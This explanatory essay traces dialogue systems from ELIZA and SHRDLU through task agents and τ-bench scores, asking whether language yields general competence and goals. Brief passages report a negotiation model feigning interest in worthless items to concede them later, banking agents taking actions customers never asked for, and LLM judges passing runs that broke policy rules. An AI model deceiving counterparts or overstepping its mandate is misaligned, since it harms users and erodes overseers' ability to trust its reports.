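# Can Conversational Systems Achieve General Intelligence? Language Understanding, General Competence and Goals

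## What is being asked about conversational systems?

Conversational systems are computer programs that talk with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. They range from telephone services that book train tickets to general assistants such as ChatGPT. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if a judge, conversing by text, cannot tell it from a human. People have disagreed ever since about whether a machine that converses well must be generally intelligent, and whether building such a machine is a route to general intelligence.

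Suppose a user says she is moving from a flat in Leeds to a house in Bristol at the end of the month and asks for help. Replying with a friendly, well-organised checklist takes fluency, but the checklist may still be wrong. For example, it may have the van arrive at nine when the estate agent only hands over the keys at noon, or allow for one trip when the furniture needs two. Avoiding these mistakes takes planning. Carrying out the plan means booking the van and redirecting the post, which a program that only produces text cannot do. If the removal firm then cancels two days before the move, a program with the goal of making the move succeed, at least in the sense that its behaviour keeps steering towards that result, finds another firm before the user asks.

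"Caring" can also describe an inner state, in which the move matters to the program. Much of the argument about goals can proceed without settling whether it does, because an observer can test whether behaviour keeps steering towards a result.

### Three claims

Much of the dispute runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Conversation is good evidence of general intelligence (the evidence claim).
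2. Learning language produces general competence, the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones (the competence claim).
3. Learning language produces goals (the goals claim).

In the house move example, if the evidence claim is true, the user can infer from a good reply that a good planner wrote it. The competence claim is about where the planning ability came from, and the goals claim is about whether the same learning would also make the program follow up when the van doesn't arrive.

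Each claim could hold without the others. For example, a system might learn to plan by practising on thousands of simulated house moves, and its designers might add language last, as an interface. An hour of searching questions might expose every weakness in its planning. Conversation would then be good evidence of the system's competence, even though neither that competence nor any goal it had came from language.

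A program could learn only from text and plan superbly, yet do nothing until somebody types a question. Language would have given it competence but no goals. A short chat might be poor evidence of that competence, because much cruder programs also do well in one. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s, used simple pattern rules to turn users' statements into questions. Some users grew so involved that they asked him to leave the room while they typed.

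A program might instead have learned from its training text to keep steering people towards one removal firm, however often they changed the subject, yet be unable to work out how many boxes fit in a van. Learning language would then have given the program a goal without general competence, and a judge could tell little about either from how easily it conversed.

People still defend the evidence claim today, though rarely on the basis of small talk alone. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist. According to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes adequate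 conversation, the middle requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the top requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argue that leading models already meet the lower two.

But an olympiad proof also reaches the judge as text in a chat window. "Conversation" can mean only pleasant talk, or it can include any problem that one person can put to another in words. The evidence claim is far more plausible if it has the wider meaning.

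### Two kinds of dialogue system

Dialogue systems are programs that converse, and for decades researchers built two kinds. A task-oriented dialogue system uses conversation to complete a defined task for the user, such as booking a flight. An open-domain chatbot converses on any subject, with no set task. *A Survey of the Evolution of Language Model-Based Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each. A user who wants expensive Thai food in Madrid gets the name and address of a restaurant that the task-oriented system looked up in a database. When a user asks the chatbot how it is doing, it replies with a pleasantry and asks the same question back.

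Until about 2020, most researchers designed task-oriented systems and systems for free conversation separately. Large language models then blurred that boundary, as Wang and colleagues note, and also the one between dialogue systems and language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, still placed Siri and Alexa mostly on the task-oriented side and ChatGPT on the side of free conversation. An assistant that chats about a move and then books the van belongs to both categories.

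### How developers build an assistant

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. People also use "language model" to mean the finished assistant, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026) distinguish the two senses in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*.

Their worked example starts with the words "So long and thanks for". The network takes this context and gives a probability for each possible next token: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. If it picks "all", the network then gives 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". The probability of continuing with "all the" is therefore 0.44 ×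 0.77, or about 0.34. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that a setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favors the most likely tokens.

Pretraining, the first stage of building an assistant, uses the same prediction. The network predicts each next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text, and the text itself provides the correct answer. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continued with "all", the penalty would be −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it continued with "that", the penalty would be −ln 0.08, about 2.53. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce these penalties. Predicting the word after "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's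 Own* takes some literary history, which gives the competence claim its initial appeal.

Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant because it continues the pattern of the text it is given. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, says that a base model "does not answer you." When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with a similar instruction, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. A request to translate "The small dog" into French produced an English sentence about a small dog crossing the road.

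Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, addresses this. Developers assemble tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to predict the response from the instruction. The model is still trained on next-token prediction, but with text that people chose for this purpose. Jurafsky and Martin observe that the exact mix of tasks may not matter much, since the model seems to learn to follow instructions in general.

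The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and in RLHF the rewards are based on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Often a smaller network then learns to predict their choices and scores answers in their place. The preferred answer need not be true. The textbook reproduces a pair of answers to the question of whether ketchup is a smoothie, in which the claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies" beat a bare "Yes". This matters for the evidence claim because developers have trained the assistant to give answers that people like, so a judge's good impression is partly a product of that training.

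Developers then train the model on tasks with checkable results, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a maths problem or writes some code, and a program checks whether the answer matches or the tests pass. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) applies the method to office software, where the checker inspects the commands the model issued, their details and their order. This training signal differs in kind from that of pretraining, which rewards resemblance to what people wrote, because RLVR rewards a result regardless of the wording the model uses to reach it. Anyone who finds goal-directed behaviour in a finished assistant therefore has to ask whether it came from pretraining or from RLVR.

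Finally, a language model can be given tools. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools, receive the results and act again. Jurafsky and Martin describe one that had to find out what device, other than the Apple Remote, could control the program the remote was designed for. It searched for the remote and found that the program was Front Row. A search for "Front Row" failed but returned some similar titles, so the agent searched for "Front Row (software)" and found the answer, the function keys on a keyboard. The model was still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens now triggered actions in the world.

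Commercial developers rarely publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI has published them for Olmo 3. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team then used a further 100 billion tokens for "midtraining", which focused on mathematics, code and general knowledge and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. Next, they trained the models to handle longer documents, then applied instruction tuning, preference training and RLVR. For the larger reasoning model, the stages up to the finished base model took about 47 days and the later stages about nine.

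Even a base model may no longer simply imitate found text, and it is hard to say which stage of training produced a given ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which one reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, whose midtraining was rich in reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama, which had no such preparation. On that evidence, reinforcement learning amplifies habits from earlier training, and neither it nor training on ordinary text can account for all of the model's competence.

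### Which system an argument is about

People often ask whether "language alone" can lead to general intelligence. The phrase fits pretraining on text but no longer fits the assistants in use, which have also learned from human ratings and checked results, and can call search engines and run code. Barolo adds that many current models train on images, audio and video as well as text, and that ChatGPT is an application built around a model, with standing instructions, safety filters and a memory.

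An argument about one of these systems may not apply to another. An agent's success in booking the van does not show that predicting text was enough to produce the ability, and the base model's failure with the moon landing is no evidence about what an assistant can do after the later stages. The competence and goals claims, as worded above, concern what comes from learning language. Results from finished assistants are evidence about them only if that contribution can be separated from the rest.

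### General intelligence, goals and agency

Authors also mean different things by general intelligence. Some mean only general competence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having the core cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, and leaves out physical skill and economic value. OpenAI's charter instead uses an economic standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports the objection that economic value is not a cognitive property.

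Other definitions are based on learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites the researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with. By that measure, planning a house move would be little evidence of intelligence in a program that had absorbed every house move on record. Generality may also come in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a five-level scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose highest level covers every cognitive task that humans can do.

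Other definitions include goals, among them a formal one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists "autonomous goal-pursuit" as a separate definition, which requires a system to form complex goals independently and pursue them. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural".

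For the claim about goals, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about even when circumstances change, whether or not a user supplied it. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense. Jurafsky and Martin use the word in a similarly weak sense when they write that a booking system has the goal of filling in the details the user intends, such as the city and the date.

Agency is the capacity to choose actions in pursuit of goals. Some authors use the word for any model that can act by calling other programs, while stronger senses require the system to set its own goals. An assistant that replaces the cancelled van is pursuing the user's goal. If it repeatedly worked to keep her in Leeds when nobody had asked for that, it might be an agent in the stronger sense. A single wrongly cancelled booking would not be enough evidence, since it could just as well be a mistake.

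## How do task-oriented dialogue systems pursue a user's goal?

To replace a cancelled van, a program needs a record of the user's goal and a way to act on it. Since about 1970, researchers have represented the goal as a stack of subgoals, a form with blanks, a guess about the speaker's plan, a set of probabilities and, most recently, a few pages of English. The goal always comes from a person, but which person it comes from and how much the program works out for itself have changed a good deal.

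### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. ELIZA could rely on pattern rules because it only had to keep people talking, but SHRDLU had to act on the user's text. According to Winograd's page on *SHRDLU*, the user typed on a teletype about a small world of objects shown on an early display screen. A simulated robot arm moved the objects, which were toy blocks, pyramids and a box on a table.

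*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes SHRDLU, a program that combined a full grammatical analysis of each sentence with knowledge of the objects and the conversation so far. A parser handled the grammar, other routines worked out which objects the words referred to, and a planner found the movements for a simulated robot arm. Because these parts worked together, SHRDLU could choose between the two readings of "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" by checking whether a blue pyramid was already on a block.

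Winograd's sample dialogue opens with the request "Pick up a big red block", which the program handled roughly as follows:

1. The parser finds a command, with "pick up" as the verb and "a big red block" as its object.
2. The meaning routines turn the object phrase into a search for anything that is a block, is red and is big. Because the phrase begins with "a", any match will do.
3. The planner receives the goal of holding the block it found. One of its rules requires a clear top before the arm can grasp a block, and a green block is in the way, so clearing the top becomes a subgoal.
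4. Clearing the top requires somewhere to put the green block. The planner finds free space on the table and moves the block there.
5. The arm grasps the red block and lifts it, and SHRDLU replies "OK".

The user then typed "Grasp the pyramid". The word "the" implies a single pyramid, but there were several, so SHRDLU replied that it didn't understand which one she meant.

The program moved the green block without being told to. If the blocks had been arranged differently, it would have found other moves that led to the same result, so it had a goal, at least in the weak sense in which a thermostat has one. Winograd wrote that it could also "remember and discuss its plans and actions". When the user asked why it had done something, it looked up the goal one level higher in its record and gave that as the reason. If there was no higher goal, it answered that the user had asked it to.

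SHRDLU did well partly because its world was closed: the program had a complete list of the objects, no block ever slipped, and nobody else moved anything. Winograd had also defined each word as a piece of program tied to those objects. When the user announced that the blue pyramid was hers, SHRDLU replied that it understood and recorded her as the owner, but it had no procedures for buying, lending or theft. To add them, Winograd would have had to write each one and make it work with all the others. It's hard to see how anyone could finish doing this for a real house move, which can involve a landlord, a lease and an unreliable removal firm.

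Winograd came to doubt the approach. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that words get their meaning from a background of shared practice that nobody can write out in full. They also argued that a request or a promise commits the person who makes it, and that a program can't take on commitments, so responsibility stays with the people who build and use it. The first argument is strongest against hand-written procedures, because a system that learns from text doesn't need anyone to write the background out, though it may not pick that background up either. The second argument applies however the program was built.

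### Filling in a form

Before those doubts reached print, Winograd had joined Daniel Bobrow and others at Xerox to work on GUS (1977), a more modest program that booked a simple return trip by air. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, credit it with introducing the frame to dialogue systems. A frame represents the details of the user's task as a set of slots, each of which can take certain values. Many slots have a question attached, which the system asks when the slot is empty.

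In the best-known GUS dialogue, the customer wants to go to San Diego on May 28. GUS asks what time she wants to leave, and she replies that she must be in San Diego before 10 am. In simplified form, the frame fills up like this:

| Slot | Question if empty | After her first sentence | After her second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From | none, a default applies | Palo Alto | Palo Alto |
| To | Where do you want to go? | San Diego | San Diego |
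| Date | What day? | May 28 | May 28 |
| Departure time | What time do you want to leave? | empty | empty |
| Arrival time | none | empty | before 10 am |

She didn't answer GUS's question, but the program recognised an arrival time and put it in the right slot. That was enough to search the timetable, and GUS offered her a flight arriving at 9.15.

GUS needed much less reasoning than SHRDLU because its designers had decided beforehand what a customer could want. The customer only supplied values for the slots they had chosen, and there was no slot for a question such as whether driving would be cheaper. Companies accepted that limit for decades because a fixed set of slots is easy to test and a customer who calls an airline usually does want a flight.

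### Inferring the speaker's plan

Around the same time as GUS, Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen tried to explain how a good travel clerk often answers a question that the customer didn't ask. They built on the work of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising, ordering and warning. Cohen and Perrault (1979) described these acts in the format that planning programs already used for physical actions, with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. To inform someone of a fact, for example, the speaker must know the fact, and afterwards the hearer knows it too. A program could then plan to say something the same way it planned to move a block.

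Understanding runs the process backwards. Allen and Perrault (1980) modelled a clerk at a railway information booth, where people came either to board a train or to meet one. Suppose a passenger asks when the train to Windsor leaves. The program reasons from the question to the plan behind it:

1. The passenger has requested a departure time, so she wants to know it.
2. Someone who wants to know when a train leaves probably plans to board it. A person meeting a train would ask about arrivals.
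3. To board, she must be at the right place at the right time, so she needs the gate as well.
4. Nothing suggests that she knows the gate, which makes it an obstacle to her plan.

The clerk therefore gives both the time and the gate. GUS could have done this only if a designer had foreseen the need and added a slot for it. Here the program infers the user's goal, and its designers give it a rule to help remove obstacles in her way.

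Plan inference worked at the booth because there were only two goals to choose from. With a wider range of topics, almost any remark fits many plans. For example, somebody who asks about trains to Windsor may be writing a novel. Each candidate plan also depends on what the speaker believes, including what she thinks the clerk believes, and researchers had to write all of this knowledge by hand. Plan inference remained influential in research, but commercial systems mostly used frames.

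### Dialogue as a decision under uncertainty

A more basic problem was that telephone systems often misheard callers. On a noisy call, a frame might contain "Turkish" when the caller had said "Thai", and nothing in the frame showed that the word was uncertain. From the late 1990s, researchers began to treat dialogue as a sequence of decisions that a program could learn to make well. In 2007, Jason Williams and Steve Young published an influential version of this approach, which modelled dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process is a model in which each action changes the state of the world with some probability and earns a reward. In a partially observable one, the decision-maker can't see the state and has to infer it from clues.

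For a restaurant system, the hidden state s is what the caller wants. The system takes an action a, such as asking a question, and then receives an observation o, which is what the speech recogniser reports. It keeps a belief b(s), a probability for each thing that the caller might want, and updates it after every turn:

b'(s') ∝ P(o | s', a) × Σ P(s' | s, a) b(s)

The sum over the old states s predicts the caller's current wish s' from the previous belief, allowing for a change of mind. The first factor is the probability of hearing o if s' is correct. The sign ∝ means that the system then rescales the results to add up to 1.

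Suppose there are only two cuisines, Thai and Turkish, and the system starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. It asks what the caller would like, and the recogniser outputs "Thai". The recogniser does this 70% of the time when callers want Thai and 20% of the time when they want Turkish. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for Thai and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for Turkish. These add up to 0.45, so the system's belief that the caller wants Thai rises to 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78.

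Next the system asks, "Did you say Thai?" Callers change their minds between turns 5% of the time, so the predicted belief in Thai is 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 0.22, which is 0.75. If the recogniser gets yes and no right 90% of the time and outputs "yes", the products are 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 for Thai and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for Turkish. Dividing the Thai product by the sum of the two gives a belief in Thai of 0.96. If the recogniser outputs "no", the belief falls to 0.25 and the system should recommend a Turkish restaurant.

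Whether the extra question is worthwhile depends on the reward. A typical choice is 20 points for a successful call minus 1 point per turn. Recommending a Thai restaurant straight after the first answer then has an expected value of 20 × 0.78 − 1, or about 14.6 points. Asking first raises the chance of success to 0.9 but uses two turns, for an expected 20 × 0.9 − 2 = 16 points, so the system should ask. If each turn lost 3 points, recommending immediately would be better, with about 12.6 points compared with 12. A developer who puts more weight on short calls therefore gets a system that guesses more often.

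In this approach, the system estimates the caller's hidden goal, but its own objective is to maximize a reward that the developers wrote. The two goals coincide only as far as the reward measures what callers want. Learning helped in practice. When Singh and colleagues (2002) trained NJFun, a telephone guide to leisure activities in New Jersey, on calls from real people, the share of callers who completed their task rose from 52% to 64%. But designers still chose the slots, and the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly with the number of slots, so researchers had to rely on approximations and usually trained their systems on simulated callers.

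### Rewarding talk

Those systems learned what to do, but often used templates for the wording. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook tried to train a system to learn what to do and how to say it together. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, with the full set worth 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The team collected 5,808 such negotiations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them.

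The imitating network wrote plausible English but gave in too easily. The researchers then had it negotiate with a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won. When they updated both copies, the language drifted away from normal English, because the reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the conversation. To counter this, they kept one copy fixed and mixed in further training on the human dialogues. Some newspapers later exaggerated this ordinary training problem, reporting that Facebook had shut down machines that had invented a secret language.

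The researchers also added a planning step, in which the program simulated how the conversation might continue after each candidate message. In negotiations with people, the version with both reward training and planning averaged 8.0 points in the deals it reached, compared with 7.1 for its partners. But it bargained harder and people walked away, so only 57% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with about 77% for the imitating network. With failed negotiations counted as zero, it averaged 4.6 points, slightly below the imitating network's 4.7.

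It also sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worthless to it so that it could "concede" the item later, a tactic nobody had programmed. The hard bargaining came from the reward and the planning, not from imitating the same human dialogues, which is relevant to the claim that learning language produces goals. But results from a small network trained on a few thousand short negotiations may not hold for models trained on trillions of tokens.

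Meta's CICERO (2022) used separate components to choose its strategy and word its messages. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Its planner predicted each player's likely moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chose moves that would do well while staying close to how people play. These choices became "intents", the moves that CICERO planned for itself and aimed to get from the player it was talking to. A language model trained on messages from some 40,000 online games then wrote messages to fit the intents. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intents or revealed too much.

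CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. The game depends on negotiation, but these results don't show how much CICERO's messages contributed. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) concluded from later games that its advantage lay mainly in strategy and that people were still better at persuasion and deception. CICERO's design makes it clear that the planner pursued the goal and the language model supplied the sentences.

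### Agents with a policy to follow

The goal is much harder to locate in a customer-service agent built on a large language model, which may have no frame and no separate planner. The company writes its rules as an ordinary document, the user explains what she wants, and the model reads both and decides at each step whether to send a message or call a tool. One network replaces the parser, the belief update and the planner. Developers gain flexibility but lose the explicit record that let SHRDLU's user ask why it had done something, though they can check the result instead.

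Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built such a check, *τ-bench*, at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

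The shop allows one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. An agent passes if the only change it makes to the shop's database is the return of the bottle, refunded to the right card, and if its messages contain both figures. Its wording can otherwise vary. Yao and colleagues concede that the rule can be too lenient, since an agent could pass even if it processed the return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires.

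The agent therefore serves two parties. In an airline task, a passenger wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The agent has to refuse and offer an alternative the policy allows, which is to cancel the ticket and book again. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, its airline score fell by more than 22 percentage points, to 10.8%. Its retail score fell by only 4.4 points, because on those tasks it had mostly relied on common sense, which happened to agree with the policy.

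The agent gave a tool or the customer wrong information in 55% of its 36 genuine failures in a retail sample, for example by picking the wrong lamp from a large stock. It chose the wrong kind of action in another quarter of them. In most of the rest, it completed only part of the request. For example, one customer wanted her address corrected on all her orders, but the agent stopped after checking one.

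### Why repeated success is lower than single success

A shop has to serve thousands of customers with the same request, so Yao and colleagues also measured how consistently an agent succeeds. Their metric, pass^k, is the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k of the successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose k of all the attempts. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimated success rate for a single attempt is 75%, but the estimate for pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

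How fast the score falls depends on whether the failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them. An agent that succeeds in 60% of all attempts would also score 60% for eight successes in a row if it always solved the same 60% of tasks and never solved the others. If it had a 60% chance on every task, it would score 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. GPT-4o's retail score fell between these extremes, dropping from 61% for one attempt to just under 25% for eight. It could do some tasks reliably and others only sometimes, although the customer's request was the same each time and little changed except the wording of the conversation.

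Repeated success is also better evidence of a goal than a single success, which may be luck. Repeated failure is harder to interpret, because an agent may consistently aim for the right result and still miscalculate.

### The successors and their scores in 2026

In τ-bench only the agent can act, but a customer with a broken phone has to press the buttons herself. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the simulated customer tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode. It models the conversation as a decentralised POMDP, in which two parties act on a shared world and each sees only part of it. The benchmark thus uses the mathematics of older dialogue managers to describe the test rather than to build the system.

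GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the retail tasks but only 34% of these new telephone-support tasks. When the researchers let the agent press all the buttons itself, GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points higher and another model, o4-mini, scored 25 points higher. A sizeable part of the difficulty was therefore getting another person to do the right thing, which takes conversational skill as much as reasoning. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a compilation of published scores, lists much higher results for later models on the telephone tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

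Scores on the older tasks should be interpreted carefully because the tests contain errors. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 47% of the airline conversations they checked, and in 13% the error made the task impossible. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops 24 of the 50 airline tasks, for reasons such as answer keys that contradict the airline's policy. On the remaining 26, the most accurate agent succeeds 83.1% of the time and scores 0.77 for consistency of outcome, where 1 means repeated runs always end the same way. Another agent is nearly as accurate, at 78.5%, but scores only 0.50 for consistency.

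In March 2026 Sierra released a harder benchmark set in a bank. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to find the rules among roughly 700 linked documents during the conversation, instead of being given a short policy. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a task draws on 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average, and some of the tools are mentioned only in the documents. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to notice that the policies on disputes and credit limits interact, act in the right order and later refuse a claim that contradicts the rules.

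GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of these tasks at the first attempt and 9.3% on all four of four attempts. Even agents given the right documents scored at most about 40% at the first attempt, so search was only part of the problem. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6% on the same measures. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test, shows three models just above 50% late in 2026, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. Its set-up may differ from Sierra's, but scores have clearly risen, and even the top model still fails nearly half the tasks.

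Sierra also found that weak agents searched once at the start and kept to their first plan, while a stronger one, GPT-5.5, searched again when the customer brought up something new, such as a medical emergency. Many models did everything the customer had asked and then did something she hadn't asked for, like filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. This may just be a poor guess about what would help, and other evidence is needed to show whether such models have goals of their own. Either way, it counts as a failure for the bank because the final records are wrong.

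Dialogue agents complete fewer of the same tasks by voice than by text. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that text agents that reason before replying completed about 85% of the tasks, while voice agents completed 26–38% with realistic noise and interruptions. The voice agents often misheard one letter of a name or an email address, so they could not confirm who the customer was and got no further. Sierra's *τ-voice* records that the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% by April 2026.

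Other developers have built similar tests. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-service tasks. An agent had to pass every check for a task, which could cover its actions, their order, its reply and the records it was supposed to leave unchanged. The systems scored between 64% and 84%. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) introduces Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which measures whether an agent succeeds twenty times in a row. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success each time would do so only about 36% of the time.

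All these tests inspect the database because the conversation can be misleading. Companies that have no answer key for their real customers often use another language model to judge from the transcript whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two methods on 2,160 runs of the airline and retail tasks. The judge gave the same verdict 98% of the time when asked again, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56% of cases. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the disagreement, but they can't explain the 11 runs in which the agent made a change that the rules forbade. The judge passed at least 10 of those runs, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple rule that compared the logged changes with the expected ones caught all 11.

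## How did open-domain chatbots develop into general-purpose assistants?

For decades, researchers judged open-domain chatbots mainly by what people thought of their replies, because there was no database to inspect after a conversation. Weizenbaum found with ELIZA that people judge generously. Later developers replaced his hand-written rules with replies copied from real conversations, and then with neural networks that learned to write their own. The networks trained on the most text could also translate, summarise and write code, which no earlier chatbot could do.

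### ELIZA

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. He kept its language rules in a separate file, called a script, so that the same program could play different parts. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who draws patients out by reflecting their own statements back at them. Weizenbaum, in *ELIZA*, his 1966 paper, discusses the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me", which the program handles roughly as follows:

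1. It looks up each word in a list of keywords and finds "I" and "everybody". As it reads, it also swaps the first and second person, so "me" becomes "you".
2. Each keyword has a rank. "Everybody" has rank 5 and "I" has rank 0, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, so the program uses the rules for "everybody".
3. A decomposition rule splits the sentence into the words before the keyword, the keyword itself and the words after it.
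4. A reassembly rule builds the reply from a stock phrase and, where the rule calls for them, some of those parts. This rule needs none of them, and ELIZA replies, "Who in particular are you thinking of?"

If "I" had ranked higher, ELIZA would have copied everything after it into a different stock phrase and replied, "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum preferred the question that "everybody" triggered, because people who use that word usually have a particular person or event in mind. That is a sensible observation, but ELIZA could only apply it mechanically, so a user who typed that everybody needs oxygen could get the same question.

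When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA typed something like "Please go on" or drew on a small memory of earlier sentences, which it reworded and stored whenever "my" was the top keyword. In the published conversation, a woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types the word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program had only taken a stored sentence from a queue, though its question reads like a therapist's insight.

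At least ELIZA's side of the conversation is authentic. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers restored the original code, ran it with the 1966 script and reproduced the published replies in all but two places. The woman's side is less certain. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares the published text with a March 1965 version, in which she hopes to get along with her father rather than her mother, and suggests that Weizenbaum drew on several conversations.

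### What Weizenbaum concluded

Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking and credits him with intelligence that she supplied herself.

Weizenbaum was still unprepared for how people reacted. In the introduction to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he describes three shocks. Some psychiatrists, including Kenneth Colby, thought such a program could develop into automated therapy for several hundred patients an hour. Users confided in DOCTOR and accused him of spying when he proposed to examine their conversations. Many people also believed that ELIZA had solved the general problem of understanding language. He concluded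 that even a brief encounter with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

"Delusional" may be too strong. The secretary who asked Weizenbaum to leave the room had watched him write the program and knew it was a machine. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them. The third reaction is better evidence of a mistake, since it involved a false belief about what the program could do. Researchers now call this tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is justified the "ELIZA effect".

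Weizenbaum also proposed a stricter test of understanding, which was whether someone can "draw valid conclusions" from what he hears, not whether he can keep a conversation going. For example, if a man says he isn't married and later mentions his wife, the listener should infer that he may be widowed, divorced or confused. ELIZA couldn't do this because it threw away nearly everything the user typed. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) added that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. DOCTOR needed very little, but someone planning a house move would need a lot more.

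### PARRY

Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, built PARRY (1971), a chatbot that simulated a male patient with paranoia. Unlike ELIZA, it had numbers for fear, anger and mistrust that changed during a conversation. *Can Expert Judges ... Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients From a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) explains that the program first classified each remark as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" raised its anger, while a threat, such as asking whether the Mafia knew where it was, raised its fear. Mistrust depended on both anger and fear. Benevolent or neutral remarks lowered all three.

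PARRY then used the topic and the three numbers to choose a reply from lists of ready-made sentences. For instance, if anger was high and the other two were moderate, it might answer a question with "Do you know what you are doing?" The same question could therefore get a polite answer early in an interview and a hostile one later.

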